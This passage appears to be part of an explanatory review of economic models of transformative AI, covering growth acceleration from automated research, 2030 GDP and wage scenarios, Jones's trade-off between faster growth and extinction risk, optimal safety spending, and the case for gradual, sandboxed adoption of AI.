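| Ekerdt and Wu | about 3/5 | 63% of the earlier rate |
| Software efficiency | above 1 | above the earlier rate |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 174% of the earlier rate |

The semiconductor figure reflects a research workforce that grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. It assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from advances in other industries, and the software figure also leaves out spillovers and other inputs. The high estimates therefore show that some fields might speed themselves up, but they do not show that the whole economy would.

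Even if the general estimate of 1/3 is right, automating research could cause a burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. The burst would fade as ideas became harder to find, unless the virtual researchers first worked out how to automate production.

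Other obstacles could slow research no matter how many virtual researchers there were. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. AI systems may also need data that only real economic activity can generate. And companies have less reason to invest in an invention if a better one will soon replace it.

Automating both research and production makes runaway growth much easier to reach. The condition becomes

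λ/(1 − *α*) > β

or, equivalently, λ/β > 1 − *α*. With capital's share *α* at one third, λ/β must exceed 2/3, which is just above Ekerdt and Wu's estimate. If production is automated and only 5% of income goes to natural resources, λ/β need only exceed 0.05, and every estimate in the table passes easily. In the equations, growth then keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Real output cannot do that, and Trammell and Korinek expect physical limits to slow growth eventually, but perhaps only after a long acceleration.

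This makes automating production more important than the 2023 draft suggested. In that draft, Trammell and Korinek gave the condition for runaway growth and, in a separate section, an estimate that φ (now written as 1 − β) was about −2, which makes β about 3. Together these imply that automating research alone would probably not cause runaway growth, but in the abstract they wrote only that AI able to improve itself would speed growth further.

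In the abstract of their September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would accelerate the transformation but "may not produce it in isolation". They also narrowed their 2023 definition of transformative AI, which was AI that broke the long stability of growth or of the labour share. In the revision, the term means AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

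### Acemoglu's case for small gains

These models describe what could happen in the long run. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% within ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He added up the savings on each task that AI makes cheaper, weighted by the task's share of spending. Even a large saving adds little to the total if AI affects only a small part of the economy.

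Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same kind of accounting for the years to 2030. Charles Jones, one of the authors, also wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*. In their notation, the gain in TFP is roughly

0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is the labour share, *m* is the fraction of work tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how often people actually use it for them, and *a* is the saving each time, measured in logarithms. Their most cautious scenario sets these at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, for a gain of 0.7%, almost the same as Acemoglu's figure. With 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, the gain is about 3%. Much of the dispute over AI's near-term effects therefore comes down to how many tasks it will reach and how soon, which the formula cannot settle.

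Trammell and Korinek object that Acemoglu's analysis covers production but leaves out research. They think economists have focused on production partly because they understand it better and partly because past automation mainly affected less skilled work. Language models may break that pattern, since one study of 11 groups of jobs found that scientists and researchers were the most exposed. The omission of research is a good reason to doubt that Acemoglu's estimate can be extended over several decades, but a weaker reason to doubt a ten-year estimate if new ideas take a long time to raise output.

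### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues compare an economy without AI to economies in which AI causes modest, substantial or extreme change. In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It may help these workers or replace them, and those it replaces must look for other jobs.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
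|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
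| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third higher than without AI, but workers as a group earn almost the same in total (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Electricians and nursing aides do well because AI does not compete with them and the rest of the economy is richer. Many office workers lose their jobs or accept lower pay. The model assumes that investors can add capital fairly easily. If they could not, more of the gain would go to existing owners, and average wages could fall.

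The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, stands to gain if businesses and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek and colleagues used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and based their starting figure for the tasks AI affects on records of how people use Claude. They say the views are their own, and they did not always choose the figure most flattering to the company. For 2026, they assume savings about a quarter as large as Anthropic researchers had estimated from conversations with Claude. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

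They also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do. Running the model on the median answers gives a result close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. The survey shows what the public expects and has little value as a forecast.

Faster research contributes little to growth in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. This is largely because the model assumes that research spending rises only in line with GDP, which rules out a sudden arrival of millions of virtual researchers, and that new ideas do not improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, so machines that build more machines play no part in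 the 15% growth rate.

Current data cannot show which scenario is closest to reality. All three start from the same levels of AI capability and use in mid-2026, and nearly all their differences appear after 2027. The small effects on employment so far fit both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one.

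## How much risk is faster growth worth, and how fast should AI be adopted?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much risk of human extinction is worth taking for the extra income if AI raises growth to 10% a year. That growth rate is between the substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose society can switch on an advanced AI for *T* years. While it is on, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year brings a probability *δ* that humanity dies out. The planner chooses *T* to maximise

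*e*<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

The first part is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is the wellbeing *u* that survivors get from their higher consumption. Death counts as zero wellbeing. Population size and the discount rate only multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

One more year of AI costs *δ* × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Setting the two equal and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the rule

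*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, based on average consumption of about $40,000 and a typical estimate of $10 million for the value of a 40-year-old's life, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. As people get richer, *v* rises because another year of life becomes more valuable relative to more goods. Society should switch the AI off when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

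If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, *v* has to rise from 6 to 10. The growth this requires depends on the risk aversion coefficient *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption. So consumption must grow by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The risk of extinction over those years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or one in three.

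When *γ* is 2, and today's consumption counts as 1, *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen 57%, to 11/7. The AI runs for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. When *γ* is 3, it runs for less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

If *δ* is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes the two risk rates as "completely made up". Doubling the rate can cut the time the AI runs from 40 years to zero, so the rule cannot guide a real decision without a far better estimate of the danger than anyone has.

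Even if people agreed on how dangerous AI is, the poor would accept more risk for faster growth than the rich would, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. Society decides once whether to adopt AI, faces the risk immediately if it does, and enjoys the benefits forever if it survives. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking instead of guessing the risk. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

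| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, with mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption, with mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds so little at *γ* = 2 because wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7. Today's level is 6, so unlimited wealth can add only one unit. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, once the planner discounts the future. The remaining half unit is about 7% of the maximum, so no extinction risk above that is worth taking. At *γ* = 1 or below, wellbeing has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume a *γ* above 1.

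A footnote in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), an extension of Jones's paper for non-economists, gives Philip Trammell's objection that new products may keep raising the ceiling. Someone with infinite wealth today can buy medicines and electronics that no fortune could have bought 1,000 years ago. If the ceiling does keep rising, faster growth would be worth more than the table suggests.

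Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In Jones's baseline, a 1% net discount rate and a 1% death rate together make a constant stream of wellbeing worth 1/0.02, or 50, times one year's amount. Halving the death rate raises the multiple to 1/0.015, or about 67. A three-in-four chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25% extinction risk, and higher consumption brings the total to about 30%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, and neither is subject to the falling value of extra consumption.

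This result depends on AI halving mortality from the first day. Real cures would take years to arrive, which would lower the cutoff. The cutoff also depends on discounting. When Jones discounts the future much less, the cutoff for infinite consumption at *γ* = 2 falls to 3% if mortality stays the same, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, it rises to 91%. Much of that 91% comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In Jones's alternative example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

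Jones (2025) presented much the same results in slides two years later: an acceptable risk of 33% with logarithmic utility, 2% or less with higher risk aversion, and about 25% if AI halves mortality.

### Safety spending, delay and extinction

The 2023 draft leaves out spending on safety, the option of waiting until AI is safer, and the possibility that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

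*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) addresses the first omission. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, and counting only people alive today, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

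Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose. The finding that some spending is worthwhile is more robust, since it held in two thirds of the runs even with no weight given to future generations.

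Safety spending does less to make a very dangerous AI worth adopting. If spending could remove at most half of a 10% risk, the remaining 5% would still be slightly above the 4.9% cutoff for *γ* = 2.

Houlden's extension first allows the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes AI's extra growth less valuable. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden then assumes AI would bring 30% growth and considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4% of all future welfare to a gain of 3.27%. The pause helps only when extra consumption loses value slowly, because a more risk-averse planner would run the AI so briefly that the pause would remove little risk.

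When Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, the original results favoured pausing only if the risk fell quickly during the pause and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. New code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed, so the table understates the case for delay.

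Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk either way, but only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Jones acknowledges that treating extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tried a version in which AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 52% when each additional person counted equally, but 36% or 8% when additional people counted for less as the population grew. These rough calculations suggest that the value a planner puts on population size can matter as much as *γ*.

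Jones also assumes that an economy without AI runs no risk of extinction, and relaxing this assumption favours faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, an economy that stops growing is still at risk. Growth can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for safety.

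### Waiting to see whether AI is harmful

Jones's planner knows the odds and decides once. Acemoglu and Lensman instead consider a planner who does not know whether a new technology is harmful, but can introduce it one sector at a time and watch what happens.

In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Their examples are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced that technology is. Sectors that can return to the old technology do so, but some cannot. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

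The planner starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate slightly, to 3.3% after 40 years.

A sector should adopt the technology if its potential damage, as a multiple of its output, is below a threshold *D*. When the two technologies start out equally productive, this is

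*D* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) × [(1 − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>)/(*μλη*) − *e*<sup>−*q*</sup>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>)]

The new technology grows at a rate *g*<sub>N</sub> and the old one at *g*<sub>O</sub>, *q* is the logarithm of the new technology's lead, and *ρ* is the discount rate. *μ* is the belief that there will be a disaster, *λ* is the disaster's arrival rate, and *η* is irreversibility, the chance that a sector cannot return to the old technology. The first fraction in the brackets compares the output gained by switching now with the chance of getting stuck this year. The second accounts for the old technology's output, which a stuck sector loses.

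Acemoglu and Lensman set *ρ* at 4%, *g*<sub>O</sub> at 2% and *η* at one half, and spread the sectors' potential damages evenly between one and five times output. In year 40, *μλη* is 0.033 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.0008. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the brackets come to about 221. Multiplying by *ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>, or 0.014, gives 3.1, so *D* is 4.1 and about 78% of sectors should have adopted. If it grows by 3.8%, the brackets come to about 603, but *ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub> is only 0.002, so *D* is 2.2 and about 30% should have adopted.

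| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Early on, the better technology spreads slightly faster because its lead grows more quickly. Later, the danger of getting stuck matters more. Damage grows along with the technology, so each unit of yearly net loss adds up to 1/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) units over all future years, or about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. A few years' delay also loses only a small share of a fast-growing technology's benefits, because most of them lie far in the future.

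The size of the effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate, and as the two converge, adoption in the model falls towards zero. With a discount rate of 6%, under the same formula, every sector uses the faster-growing technology by about year 24 and the slower-growing one by about year 31, which reverses the order.

The result also assumes that damage grows with the technology's abilities. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage fixed and find that faster growth then means faster adoption. They argue that growing damage fits AI better, since a model that writes better can also produce better disinformation. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, but less plausible for harms such as errors, which may become rarer as models improve.

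The journal version is more careful on this point. The 2023 abstract required only that damages be proportional to the productivity gains, while Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 abstract requires them to be "large and proportional", and the introduction advises readers to interpret the conclusions with caution. The case for gradual adoption is stronger than the result about growth. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in their *Online Appendix* that this case still holds when sectors also differ in how much they gain from the technology and how easily they can reverse its adoption.

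### Firms, taxes and sandboxes

Firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm's own damage is the square root of the damage to society, so a sector that could do damage worth four times its output would act as if the damage were worth only twice its output. At 2.6% growth, the sector would adopt around year 29, while a social planner would wait until about year 40.

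A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = *μλη* × (social damage − private damage)/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)

as a share of the sector's output with the new technology. For the sector above, the tax starts at about 71% of output and falls to 12% by year 40, as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Setting the right tax for every sector would produce the best possible pattern of adoption, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector's potential damage.

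A uniform tax requires less information, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. It works perfectly only if the sectors that could do the most damage to society also have the most to lose themselves. Social media companies that profited from disinformation, for example, would still be among the first to adopt. In the extreme case where the most dangerous sectors always have the least to lose, the best uniform tax stops every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt at once.

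Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", in which less dangerous sectors may adopt freely while the others wait until a set date. The government needs to know which sectors are the most dangerous, but not the exact damage each might do. In the model, a well-chosen sandbox always improves on no regulation, and combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. But if the date is too late, society gives up useful output for little extra safety.

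### Does waiting reveal the harm?

The planner in this model learns at the same speed whether one sector or every sector uses AI. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and argue that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widely used. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and considers what happens when harms appear only through real use.

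Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). But using it everywhere reveals whether it is harmful, so society can stop if it is and otherwise gain another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.5, compared with zero if society never uses AI. In this case, it is better to try AI at once, despite the expected loss in the first period.

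This works because society can stop. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds the same reason for caution as Acemoglu and Lensman, although limited use can still be worthwhile for what it reveals. The disagreement therefore depends on which harms people can discover without widespread use. Researchers can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before it is released. It is much harder to discover what years of chatbot use do to students, and Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of a sector that may be unable to go back. For harms like that, small trials make more sense than waiting or adopting AI everywhere.

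Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) build such trials into regulation in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They reject taxes based on expected harm because developers hold different beliefs about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. Instead, the regulator would first decide whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require testing, and after testing would decide whether to release or withdraw it. They call the testing stage a sandbox, the same term Acemoglu and Lensman use for delaying adoption across whole sectors, but here it produces information about a particular system. In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, though in practice it would depend on whether the tests detect the important harms.

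### Why the two models differ

Faster growth always justifies more risk in Jones's model, but it can justify slower adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's. This is mainly because extinction, the risk in Jones's model, would kill the same number of people however quickly AI was raising output, while the damage from Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster grows as the technology advances.

The planners are also cautious for different reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is cautious because some sectors cannot reverse adoption and because waiting brings information. Jones's planner cannot learn by waiting, and is cautious because rich people gain little from becoming richer and have more to lose by dying. If the planner in Jones's first model valued all extra output equally, as Acemoglu and Lensman's does, it would value a year of life at only one year's consumption and would keep the AI running forever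 as long as growth exceeded the yearly risk of extinction.

Acemoglu and Lensman's approach suits harms that society can survive and learn from, such as disinformation or damage to education, but is poorly suited to extinction because it treats all damage as lost output that enough extra production could offset. They note this limitation and suggest adding risk aversion in future work. A model with both risk aversion and learning could be used to analyze a danger that is both fatal and uncertain, where waiting is most valuable if warning signs appear before the disaster.
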